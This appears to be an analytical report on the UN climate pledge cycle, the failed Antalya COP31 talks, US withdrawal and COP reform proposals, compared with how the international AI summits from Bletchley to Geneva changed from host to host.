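The new pledges caused little of the 2025 drop, although they arrived at the same time. In UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), changes of method account for 0.1°C of the improvement, and the American withdrawal was about to cancel another 0.1°C. UNEP concluded that the new NDCs had "barely moved the needle". Climate Action Tracker came to the same conclusion after the round ended. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) still projects 2.6°C of warming based on 2030 and 2035 targets, and describes collective climate action as having stalled for five years.

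The cycle's supporters use the more flattering comparison, from over 4°C to 2.6°C. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026) argues that humanity would be headed for well over 4°C of warming without UN climate cooperation. He runs the secretariat, so he is not a neutral judge, but the claim deserves an answer because a fall of that size would be an enormous achievement.

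These two figures aren't directly comparable. The 4°C projections are for a world with little further climate policy, while the 2.6°C projection is for one where every government keeps every promise. A fairer comparison would use 2.8°C, the projection under current policies, which is still more than a degree below 4°C.

Successive rounds of pledges can also be compared with each other. In 2015 the secretariat calculated that the first round would lead to 2.7°C of warming, almost the same as today's projection of 2.6°C. UNEP's estimate at the time was higher, at roughly 3 to 3.5°C. Depending on which starting figure is used, two further rounds of pledges have lowered projected warming by between 0.1°C and nearly 1°C. The models have changed too, so neither number should carry much weight. But much of the fall in projected warming from 4°C had already happened by the time the Paris conference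 opened, before the five-year cycle existed.

### Cheap solar panels and national politics

Clean energy has become much cheaper since 2015, and some of that drop would have happened without any pledges. UNEP reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. According to Stiell, renewables made up over 85 per cent of the power capacity added worldwide last year, and more than 90 per cent of new renewable projects produce electricity more cheaply than fossil-fuel equivalents. A government can build a solar farm because it is the cheapest option and still list it in its NDC.

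Climate pledges may also have helped make solar panels cheaper. Governments that had promised to cut emissions bought and subsidised panels while they were still expensive, and the growing market helped bring the price down. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but nobody can directly measure how much of that policy governments would have adopted without the Paris Agreement.

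National politics also makes it harder to tell how much the pledge cycle contributes to new targets. At the Bonn meeting in June 2025, the British delegate said the country's target, a cut of at least 81 per cent from 1990 levels by 2035, builds on a carbon budget already set in British law. Norway's climate act makes its target of 70 to 75 per cent binding. It seems likely that both governments would have had targets of about this size without the cycle, and that it gave them an occasion to present them abroad. Politics can also undo a pledge. Climate Action Tracker says the United States, Canada and New Zealand are rolling back their climate action "at a staggering level". New Zealand had presented its new target at the same Bonn meeting.

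A country can also strengthen its target without lowering its emissions. Summarising the 2026 UNEP report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj wrote that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets well above the emissions that current trends would produce (Rogelj, 2026, on social media). If a country's emissions are heading for 80 million tonnes in 2035, for example, and it tightens its target from 100 million to 95 million, it will meet the new target easily without any extra cuts. In such cases, Climate Action Tracker ignores the target and uses the projected emissions.

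### Does review make people try harder?

There is no real-world comparison group, so Barrett and Dannenberg created one in a laboratory. Volunteers played a game in groups for real money, choosing between keeping money and contributing to a common good. Each group set a collective target, then its players pledged individual contributions and finally decided what to give. Players were free to break their pledges. Only some groups went through a review, which carried no penalty.

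Games of this kind set each player's interest against the group's. Suppose five players have 10 euros each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they contribute and divides it equally among them. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with 20 euros. But a player who gives one euro gets only 40 cents back, so each player is better off keeping the money, whatever the others do. A government deciding whether to close a coal plant is in a similar position, because it pays the cost and most of the benefit goes to other countries.

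Review led the players to set higher targets and pledge more, but it had little effect on how much they contributed to the common good.

If governments behave like the players, ever larger NDCs would be poor evidence of growing effort. However, a player in a laboratory risks a few euros and faces strangers for an hour, while voters, courts and opposition parties may use a critical review against a government for years. Governments also seem to pledge more cautiously than the players did. In UNEP's latest figures, keeping all the pledges would lower projected warming by only 0.2°C compared with continuing current policies, so the larger failing is that the pledges are too small.

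Tingley and Tomz (2022) tested whether foreign criticism affects domestic support for compliance in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*. They ran survey experiments on national samples of Americans, some of whom read that foreign countries had criticised the United States over its record under the Paris Agreement. The criticism raised support for complying. The effect was larger when the country had done part of what it promised than when it had done nothing, and the government could weaken this effect by responding to the criticism. Democrats were far more receptive than Republicans. Criticism from allies and criticism from adversaries did not differ significantly in their effects.

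This supports Keohane and Oppenheimer's idea that review works through domestic politics, though survey answers are weak evidence of what governments will do. It also suggests that shaming has the least effect where it is most needed, on governments that have done nothing and on voters who doubt the case for climate action. Because the official reviews avoid shaming anyone, any shaming has to come from other governments, campaigners and projects such as Climate Action Tracker.

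### The case for waiting

Supporters of the Agreement accept much of this evidence. Nathan Cogswell of the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, writes that global emissions are still rising and resources are still insufficient, but maintains that international cooperation made the past decade's progress possible (Cogswell (2026), in *What the Paris Agreement Was Built to Do*). Supporters also commonly argue that a pledge cycle needs several rounds before its effect can show.

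This point has some merit, because the cycle has barely run once in full. Governments wrote their first pledges before the Agreement existed and their second before the first global stocktake, so only the 2025 pledges followed one. The reviews of individual countries are newer still. By November 2026, 140 parties had submitted their first progress reports under the Agreement's transparency rules, and experts had completed 112 reviews, according to the Antalya draft. Most of those reviews came too late to influence the 2025 pledges. The round due around 2030 will be the first in which a typical government writes its new pledge after experts have reviewed its progress.

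Supporters can also point out that emissions growth has slowed, from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since. UNDP calls the latest NDCs "stronger than ever", with clearer plans and broader coverage. It is partly assessing its own work, since UN agencies helped 61 of the 128 parties prepare their pledges. Better plans may well make the next round stronger, but they have not yet lowered the projections.

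Another five-year round of pledges that changes nothing would make the problem worse. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level add around 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C (Desdemona Despair reproduces the passage). The 2030 pledges will follow a second stocktake and a full set of country reviews. If they again leave projected warming unchanged, it will be much harder to argue that the cycle only needs more time.

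## What happens at the climate talks when the host fails or a major country leaves?

COP hosts rotate, as AI summit hosts do, and the climate talks will have several more hosts before the next round of pledges is due around 2030. Hosts can fail in different ways. In 2019 the host cancelled a month before the opening. In 2026 the conference took place, but its presidency could not get governments to agree on the main text. The permanent institutions helped far more with the cancellation than with the failure to agree.

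### Madrid at a month's notice

Brazil had offered to host COP25 in 2019 but withdrew in November 2018, a month after Jair Bolsonaro won its presidential election. Chile agreed to host instead, but a rise in metro fares set off mass protests in Santiago, and on 30 October 2019 President Sebastián Piñera cancelled plans to hold the conference there. Spain offered Madrid the next day, the COP's Bureau accepted the day after that, and the conference opened on 2 December as planned.

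Chile kept the presidency, so its environment minister, Carolina Schmidt, chaired the conference in Madrid. Governments did not have to renegotiate the agenda, and the secretariat's staff, who were already organising the COP, continued their work for the new location.

Some of this was luck, since Spain had a willing government and an available exhibition centre. But if Spain had not offered, Bonn was the default venue, and it had hosted a full COP in 2017 under Fiji's presidency. The Bureau also mattered because it could accept Spain's offer on behalf of nearly 200 governments.

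The conference was a disappointment. It overran by two days, and governments could not agree on rules for international carbon markets, which they settled only in 2021. The change of venue was probably not the cause, because they had also failed to agree on those rules a year earlier in Katowice, where the talks had not been moved.

### Two presidents in Antalya

Turkey and Australia spent months arguing over which of them would host COP31. By the time they settled the matter in November 2025, Ethiopia was already known to be the host of the following COP, according to Mersie in *COP30 reporters' notebook*. If neither had given way, the conference would have gone to Bonn, so the dispute threatened their own plans to host more than the meeting itself.

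Turkey and Australia agreed to split the job of running COP31. According to C2ES, Turkey would host in Antalya and run the "action agenda", the programme of voluntary initiatives around the talks, while Australia would preside over the negotiations. Murat Kurum, Turkey's environment minister, became COP31 president, and Chris Bowen, Australia's climate minister, became president of negotiations. Power Shift Africa's *History*, an account by an African campaign group, calls the arrangement unprecedented and notes that the UNFCCC mediated it. It also reports criticism from veteran observers, who argued that the two struggled to project a single authority and left competing drafts unresolved for too long.

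The talks were already in trouble, however. At the June session in Bonn, negotiators had failed to agree on many issues, including emissions cuts and money for adapting to climate change, and many diplomats lamented a loss of trust, according to Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026). Those sessions are meetings of the COP's permanent bodies and have no host government seeking prestige, so the joint presidency cannot fully explain what happened in November.

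The conference opened on 9 November. In the early hours of 15 November, after a week of technical talks, Kurum divided the remaining work into four tracks, two of them led by ministers. He also announced a "Divan", a frank conversation among all the ministers in one room, with no text to negotiate (Kung 2026, *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks*).

Delegates spent much of the second week on the "cover decision", an optional text in which a presidency tries to gather the political messages of a COP. The first draft, 18 pages long, came out on 16 November and included a call for faster action to phase out fossil fuels. The second draft, released three days later, did not explicitly mention fossil fuels. Delegates then waited for a third until the early hours of Sunday 22 November, when the conference was already more than a day late.

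By then the text was called the Antalya pact. It reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C but acknowledged that warming would pass that level in the coming years. It set targets for electrification and carbon capture. The pact promised to triple adaptation funding by 2035 but gave no baseline or sum, and it no longer included a proposal for at least $120 billion a year.

Everyone entered the final session knowing the pact would fail, according to The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), an eyewitness account by the political scientist Jen Iris Allan. Darragh O'Brien, the Irish minister who spoke for the EU, was the first to reject it. When Ghana's environment minister, Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, began a statement for the 54 countries of the African Group, Kurum cut her off after about a minute to finish introducing the text. Stiell, the secretariat's head, walked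 up to advise him, and a live microphone caught Kurum telling Stiell to take his seat. Agyeman-Rawlings later accepted an apology and started again.

At least 32 countries rejected the pact, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). These presumably include all 27 EU members. Kurum announced that there was no consensus, and the longest COP in history ended without a cover decision.

### What governments adopted anyway

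Governments adopted many decisions on the formal agenda at Antalya. Carbon Brief says many newspapers were therefore wrong to report that the talks had ended with no agreement at all. Governments extended by three years a programme on "just transition", which concerns workers and communities that depend on fossil fuels, and agreed to set up a related mechanism in phases. They also took decisions on measuring progress in adaptation, on the fund that pays for it and on climate finance, along with seven decisions on technology. Stiell also lists a new platform to help the least developed countries carry out their adaptation plans.

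Earlier COPs or the treaties had mandated these agenda items, while the cover decision was the presidency's own project. Two Melbourne academics quoted by Carbon Brief call such texts "add-ons" to the formal negotiations. Past talks support that description. Power Shift Africa lists two earlier COPs that failed to adopt an overall outcome, at The Hague in 2000 and Copenhagen in 2009, and the yearly talks continued after both.

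Still, the outcomes were mostly modest, and governments made the least progress on the items closest to the pledge cycle. They could not agree on the programme for speeding up emissions cuts, on guidance about the features of NDCs, or on how the UNFCCC should make decisions. All three went to the next session under Rule 16, which automatically carries over unfinished items. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, list two further failures, on the side effects of climate policies and on guidance to a fund that supports developing countries.

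The NDC item covers guidance on national climate pledges, which negotiators have put off since 2018. Countries must submit their next pledges even without this guidance, and a deal in Ethiopia in late 2027 would come about two years before those pledges are due. But Rule 16 only puts the item back on the agenda, and that has now happened several times without a result.

### Rival accounts of the failure

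The EU, Panama and several island states said the pact failed because it did not name fossil fuels. The African Group said the text was weak because rich countries had not paid what they had promised, though the group could have supported the pact despite objecting to parts of it. Kurum complained of people "hung up on one word or phrase", and Bowen blamed geopolitics. The next day, there were calls in Australia for Bowen to resign (Menon and Jackson, 2026, *COP flop triggers backlash in Australia; Pacific nations express despair*).

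Chatterjee and Kung, writing for Third World Network, a Malaysia-based advocacy organisation, put most of the blame on the EU. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text explicitly mentioned the need to move away from fossil fuels. The EU and its allies also told the presidency that they would reject any outcome without a roadmap for doing so. Brazil's presidency had taken on that roadmap after governments left it out of the Belém outcome a year earlier. EU ministers claimed that 130 countries supported them. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, and Third World Network has long sided with developing countries against the EU.

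Allan, who has no obvious stake in the quarrel, supports part of the story. Around 130 countries had signed a letter asking for the outcome to reflect the 2023 commitment on fossil fuels. The press portrayed the signatories as a large blocking group, but far fewer objected on the floor, and a delegation risks little by signing a letter. Allan also saw the EU's delegation leave to speak to the press while the Arab Group was speaking, which helped the EU's version reach the public first.

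Power Shift Africa's account begins earlier, when the fossil-fuel wording was removed between the first and second drafts. It says Saudi Arabia and the Arab Group lobbied relentlessly for the removal. It also criticizes the EU for refusing to negotiate seriously about money.

These accounts are largely compatible. The EU and its allies objected to a pact without the roadmap and stopped the final text. But Chatterjee and Kung also report that other countries had warned the presidency they could not join a consensus on a text that included voluntary initiatives such as the roadmap, so a more skilful president might well have failed too. The presidency could have aimed lower. Cover texts usually emerge late, as a synthesis of the talks, and an editorial in the Hindu, which Carbon Brief cites, criticises the presidency for pushing one early on.

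### How far a host can steer

The electrification target shows the influence of a presidency and its limits. The presidency made electrification a main theme and promoted a global target for electricity to supply 35 per cent of final energy consumption by 2035, up from roughly a fifth today. Final consumption is the energy that households, vehicles and factories use, excluding what power stations burn. Around 80 countries signed up, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

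Because the presidency also drafted the cover decision, it could put the target into the proposed pact, where it would have become an aim of all the parties. An earlier draft tied the target to the existing goals of tripling renewable energy and doubling the rate of efficiency gains by 2030, but the final draft dropped the explicit link (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). Without that link, a country could move towards the target by running more cars and boilers on electricity from coal.

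When the pact failed, the 80 signatures were all that remained, and no COP decision obliges the signatories to report on what they do.

A host has less influence over the formal agenda because anyone can propose items for it. Countries and groups proposed at least eight additions before the Belém conference, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). Brazil's presidency combined several of the most divisive issues into its own package and got it adopted, so a host can sometimes succeed by writing the main text. This works only if no large group decides it would rather have no agreement than accept the host's text.

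### The American withdrawal

Losing a major country does more lasting damage than a bad host, whose term ends after a year. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but under Article 28 no country could give notice until three years after the Agreement took effect, and leaving took another year after that. The United States therefore did not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country became a party again on 19 February 2021, 107 days after it had left.

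The second withdrawal was quicker because the three-year wait had expired. Trump ordered it on 20 January 2025, the UN received the notice a week later, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. Since then the United States has not had to submit NDCs or reports under the Agreement. Biden's government had met the deadline for a 2035 target by submitting one in December 2024, but the next government did not intend to keep that pledge.

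The United States remained in the 1992 convention after leaving the Paris Agreement, so it still has to report its emissions and contribute to the secretariat's budget. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered a withdrawal from the convention as well, along with dozens of other international bodies. This also requires a year's notice, so the country could not leave before January 2027. Rejoining might be harder this time, because the Senate approved the convention in 1992 and American lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin without a new Senate vote.

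The pledge cycle continued without the United States, the second-largest emitter, and most other countries submitted their pledges. But American politics strongly influenced the design of the Paris Agreement. Claudio Angelo of Brazil's Climate Observatory, one of 16 specialists interviewed for Carbon Brief's *COP experts*, calls it an irony that the United States left a system "tailor-made" for it. Other countries accepted weaker obligations partly to keep the Americans in, and those obligations remain weak now that the Americans have left.

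A permanent institution makes it easy for a country that leaves to return. When the United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021, the process took 30 days, and the rules, registry and timetable were the same as when it left.

### Who pays for the secretariat?

The withdrawal also left a gap in the secretariat's budget. Under the budget deal of June 2025, the United States officially owes 22 per cent of the core budget for 2026 and 2027, or about 18 million euros. China's share rose from 15 to 20 per cent, or about 16 million euros. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of the American businessman Michael Bloomberg, promised to cover the American contribution after Trump stopped paying.

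American payments had been unreliable before that. In 2024, Biden's last year, the government paid its dues of 7.2 million euros and cleared 3.4 million in arrears that had built up since 2010. Together, these payments equalled more than a quarter of the office's annual core budget, which was about 37 million at the time.

Money from outside the core budget pays for most of the secretariat's work, and it is less secure. In mid-2024, Reuters reported that funding for that year was at least 57 million euros short. The secretariat did not hold its regional climate weeks that year and cut back services at the June talks in Bonn.

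None of this stopped the pledges, since a registry and a calendar are cheap to run. Expert reviews need far more labour, so a long funding shortage would probably affect them more. They are also the part of the cycle that has only just started to work. A private foundation can fill the gap for a while, but unlike a party to the convention, it has no treaty duty to keep paying.

### Proposals for reform

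In July 2026, months before Antalya, Stiell called for changes to the way COPs negotiate, according to Nitnaware's *It is time for reform in COP negotiation methods* (2026). On 3 December he announced changes the secretariat would make on its own. It will try to make each summit build on the last, advise presidencies more directly on their priorities and negotiating strategies, and use diplomacy throughout the year to spot obstacles, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026). This shifts some influence from the host to the permanent staff without changing the treaty. However, a president can still ignore the advice, as Kurum did in front of a full hall.

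Other reformers want to hold the negotiations in Bonn every year and let leaders meet separately, wherever a government invites them. Negotiators would then meet next to the secretariat, and the host of a leaders' summit would not have to rescue a negotiated text. A fixed venue would also be useful if countries stopped volunteering to host. *Climate's Winter Olympics* (Steven, 2026) raises that possibility after Antalya, comparing COPs with the Games, which few cities want to stage. In Carbon Brief's collection, Thomas Hale of Oxford University complains that the cost and complexity of a COP use up scarce resources, and he would add many smaller regional meetings.

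But Kaveh Guilanpour of C2ES argues in the same collection that leaders come to a COP because of the negotiations. Officials meeting alone in Bonn might have calmer talks but less authority to compromise. The June 2026 session was discouraging because it had the fixed venue and no leaders, yet got stuck on many of the same disputes.

Christiana Figueres, who ran the secretariat when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, suggests a public oath of office, which the Bureau might administer, to remind COP presidents that they serve all the parties. Monserrat Madariaga Gomez de Cuenca, an environmental lawyer, also sees presidents pursuing "success" and "legacy" in a job that should be neutral, but she proposes spelling out their duties.

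An oath would be easy to introduce but hard to enforce. In Antalya, some developing countries suspected that the presidency was consulting only rich ones, while campaigners thought that oil producers had got their way over the text. Both groups could have accused Kurum and Bowen of breaking such an oath. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher formerly at the secretariat, doubts that small procedural changes can help if the real problem is that COPs do not take decisions in line with the science. She calls another popular idea, setting criteria for hosts, a non-starter.

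A more modest change would be to stop writing cover decisions. One developing country asked the presidency in Antalya to do this, according to Chatterjee and Kung's sources, and a negotiator from another suggested a declaration in the presidency's own name. No rule requires a cover decision, and a host's declaration could fail to attract support without making the whole conference look like a failure. But the talks would lose texts that sometimes contain commitments no formal agenda item would have produced.

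The most ambitious proposals concern the consensus rule. After Antalya, Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, said that a small minority had hijacked the process and that the EU would propose changes to decision-making, according to APA's *Nach Scheitern will EU-Kommissar Klimagipfel-Regeln ändern* (2026). Antalya is an awkward example for the EU to use, because if only 32 or so countries had voted against the pact, a two-thirds majority would have adopted it over the EU's objections. A stronger text might also have had a chance if all of the roughly 130 countries that signed the letter on fossil fuels had voted for it, since they make up about two-thirds of the parties. Allan's account gives good reason to doubt that they would have.

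Figueres points to a milder option, which is to stop treating consensus as unanimity. At Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the COP declared a consensus over Bolivia's lone objection, though a president could hardly have overruled the whole EU that way.

Changing the formal rule is harder still. Erika Lennon, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, wants governments to adopt the draft rules of procedure with their voting provision, but the convention requires them to do so by consensus. Bernice Lee of Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that amending the convention instead would require the agreement of three-quarters of the parties, followed by ratification at home. Antalya left the item on decision-making unfinished, so Rule 16 puts it on the agenda in Ethiopia in 2027, whether or not the host wants to take it up.

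## How have the AI summits changed from host to host?

The AI summits have no equivalent of Rule 16, so unfinished business carries over only if the next host chooses to take it up. The first summit, at Bletchley, had about 150 participants and focused mainly on the dangers of the most advanced AI. India's six-day summit in February 2026 drew hundreds of thousands of visitors, and the declaration that governments endorsed there does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

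The last row of the table lists which of the 28 countries that met at Bletchley are missing from each later text.

| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi | Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | 16–21 February 2026 | 21–22 June 2027 |
| Gap since the last summit | – | about 7 months | about 9 months | about 12 months | about 16 months |
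| Official title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | India AI Impact Summit | Geneva AI Summit |
| Guests | 28 countries and the EU, with companies and researchers | About 30 governments, with leaders meeting online | About 90 countries invited | Governments and companies, with the public admitted on the first days | Governments, international bodies, companies, researchers, civil society |
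| Main themes | Risks of the most advanced AI | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | Seven themes, mostly about access and development | Prosperity for all, and trustworthy use |
| Place of safety | Main subject | One theme of three | Part of one track of five | Security and trust as one theme of seven | Part of one priority of two |
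| Signed | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | 58 countries and two organisations on an early list | 90 countries and two organisations | No text yet |
| Bletchley countries missing | None | Brazil, China, Ireland (ministers' text) | US, UK, Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey (early list) | Nigeria, Turkey | – |

### A deadline that keeps moving

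The gap between summits has grown every time. A promise made at Bletchley to do something "by the next summit" allowed about 200 days, while the same promise at New Delhi would have allowed about 485. Such a deadline depends on when the next host schedules its summit, so the time allowed grew without any government deciding to give companies more.

The two summits after Bletchley also missed their planned dates. The UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release from Bletchley's opening day, announced that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley. The Seoul summit was about three weeks late, and the Paris summit was more than three months late.

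Delays like these matter because the technology changes quickly. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants expected a new generation of considerably more powerful models the following year. A company could therefore release a new generation before a 16-month promise was due. Dennis and colleagues thought an interval of six to nine months between summits might suit the pace of AI, though they acknowledged that this schedule is hard to maintain when the guests include heads of government.

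Still, a long gap between summits with a fixed date may be better than a short gap without one, because companies can plan around the date. On 6 July 2026, Switzerland announced the exact days of the Geneva summit, almost a year ahead, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports.

The texts governments sign do not always name the next summit. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments looked forward to "meeting again in 2024", and in Seoul they named the French summit. The Paris statement, in the copy released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists four "next AI milestones" for following up on commitments, including a summit in Kigali and a conference in China but not the summit in India. The New Delhi declaration names no later meeting.

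### How a country becomes host

Countries volunteer to host, and there is no formal procedure for choosing between them. Britain decided to host the first summit, at Bletchley, and arranged there for South Korea and France to host the next two. Organizers did not continue this practice. In January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, nobody had announced who would follow France. Dennis and colleagues correctly guessed India, because it was co-chairing the Paris summit.

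Switzerland's route to hosting is the best documented. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department covers communications, expressed interest while attending the Paris summit. The government made its intention public four months later in the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), although nobody had yet accepted the offer. The Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the government had worked out the plans with India and secured the money, but still left the final decision to the New Delhi summit. President Guy Parmelin made the announcement there on 19 February. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he also looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028.

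Each host has worked with the host before or after it. Britain co-chaired Seoul, India co-chaired Paris, and Switzerland prepared its hosting offer with India. This is close to a troika, but with two members instead of three, and it has probably helped to keep the chain of hosts unbroken.

The event passes from host to host more reliably than its agenda, which the host government largely writes. Britain published five objectives for Bletchley two months before the summit. A French team under Anne Bouverot prepared the Paris summit. One of its working groups, on governance, brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups for seven months, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. India chose its own themes for its programme. Rösti's department is leading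 preparations for Geneva, with the foreign and economics ministries.

### What Bletchley handed on

At Bletchley, governments including the United States and China agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Participants also raised eight matters that were more ambitious and agreed to return to them in South Korea and France. Some thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested that a developer might have to prove a model safe before releasing it, or that governments should test models while companies were still training them. The list also covered open-source models, interference in elections, and whether poorer countries would share in the benefits.

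According to the UK Government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), Britain and South Korea widened the agenda for the second summit, in Seoul, to include innovation and inclusivity, but also planned for selected companies to report on their Bletchley promises.

The ministers' text, reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), is in some ways more precise than Bletchley's. The ministers described two severe risks: models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

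The leaders' declaration had far fewer signatories than the ministers' statement. The G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU signed it, pledging to "protect and promote democratic values". That wording may have been one reason China did not sign, though China also did not sign the ministers' statement, which did not contain the phrase.

The Paris statement does not mention the thresholds. Of the eight issues from Bletchley, it mainly covers open models and benefit sharing.

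### Paris and the safety report

France organised its summit in five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was part of the trust track. Two "Science Days", a "Cultural Weekend" and dozens of side events took place around the two official days.

The loudest complaints concerned the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that countries had backed at Bletchley. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit and wrote about it for RUSI, recalls that the new report was discussed in a back room. Companies and researchers presented safety frameworks and new security threats at sessions that participating organisations had hastily arranged in hotels around Paris. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* also describes the report as consigned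 to a back room while executives were given prominence, and quotes Bouverot dismissing existential risks as "science fiction".

Both writers wanted a safety summit, so any broad agenda would have disappointed them. But they agree on where the report ended up, and the statement supports their wider complaint. Its signatories commend the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but don't ask what became of them. The only risk they name is to "information integrity". Transformer overstates the case in writing that Paris ignored the earlier promises entirely, since the statement does mention them, though only in one clause.

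Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the draft's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### The French case for a bigger summit

France had a serious argument for widening the agenda. AI affects jobs, electricity supply and public services in countries that will never build an advanced model, and their governments have little reason to attend a small meeting about extreme risks. The Paris signatories wanted to reduce digital divides, help developing countries build their own AI capacity and avoid "market concentration". They described their discussion of AI and energy as the first at a summit. A group of founders also launched a platform to support public-interest AI with data, computing power and training.

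António Guterres, then the UN Secretary-General, made a similar case in a speech published by the United Nations. He said that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" and warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Dennis and colleagues, whose main concern was safety, also saw some merit in a larger summit because it could include emerging AI powers such as India and cover neglected subjects.

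The longer guest list brought a wider range of signatories. Seven African countries were on the early list, compared with three at Bletchley. China, which had signed neither Seoul text, also signed. France had worked to secure China's support. Presidents Macron and Xi issued a joint declaration on AI governance in May 2024, and Bouverot visited Beijing that November.

France also had commercial motives. Macron announced 109 billion euros of private investment in French AI, and Transformer complains of endless promotion for Mistral, a French developer. These motives don't invalidate the argument about poorer countries. But the wish to include more people cannot explain why the scientific report on safety got so little attention, because a summit with five tracks and a week of side events had room for it.

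### Why two allies refused to sign

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement. The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer added that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, according to Reuters.

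The American government gave no immediate reason. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. Many suspected that the statement's language on diversity and inclusion was part of the problem. RUSI's account also cites a Times report that the Americans had demanded a text that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

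If that report is right, France met only one of the three demands. The final statement omits existential risk but refers to the UN several times and to the environment at some length. The text was nearly settled before anyone arrived. According to the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note to EU governments, they received the text on 7 February, three days before the opening. Transformer had leaked a draft the previous week and later found the final version identical.

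No small edit would have satisfied both countries that refused, because Britain wanted more on security and governance while the Americans apparently wanted less on several subjects. The British explanation looks weaker in hindsight, because a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less on global governance and nothing specific on national security.

Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey are missing from Canada's published list, although some may have joined later. That list has 60 names, including the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action gives 63, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64.

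### New Delhi's seven themes

India organised its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars:

- developing people's skills
- widening access to AI for social empowerment
- secure and trusted AI
- energy efficiency
- AI in science
- democratising AI resources, such as computing infrastructure
- economic growth and social good

The declaration comes closest to Bletchley's subject in its third theme, where governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, at least once under every theme. The declaration does not mention the earlier summits. The companies' new pledges concerned data on how people use AI and its performance in under-represented languages.

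Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, writes that the summit was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. Some guests welcomed the change of subject. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked the official slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and told Perrigo that no credible summit in the West would have chosen it. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, was still waiting for a discussion of lost jobs, power infrastructure and the effect on artists.

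### How many endorsed it?

Reports differ on how many joined the New Delhi Declaration because countries kept joining. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives the official count on 21 February as 88 countries and international organisations. The National (2026) correctly separates this into 86 countries and two organisations, though some headlines reported 88 countries.

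Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has an intermediate list of 89 endorsers, which includes Bangladesh but not the other two. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has the fullest list, which adds Colombia for a total of 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency).

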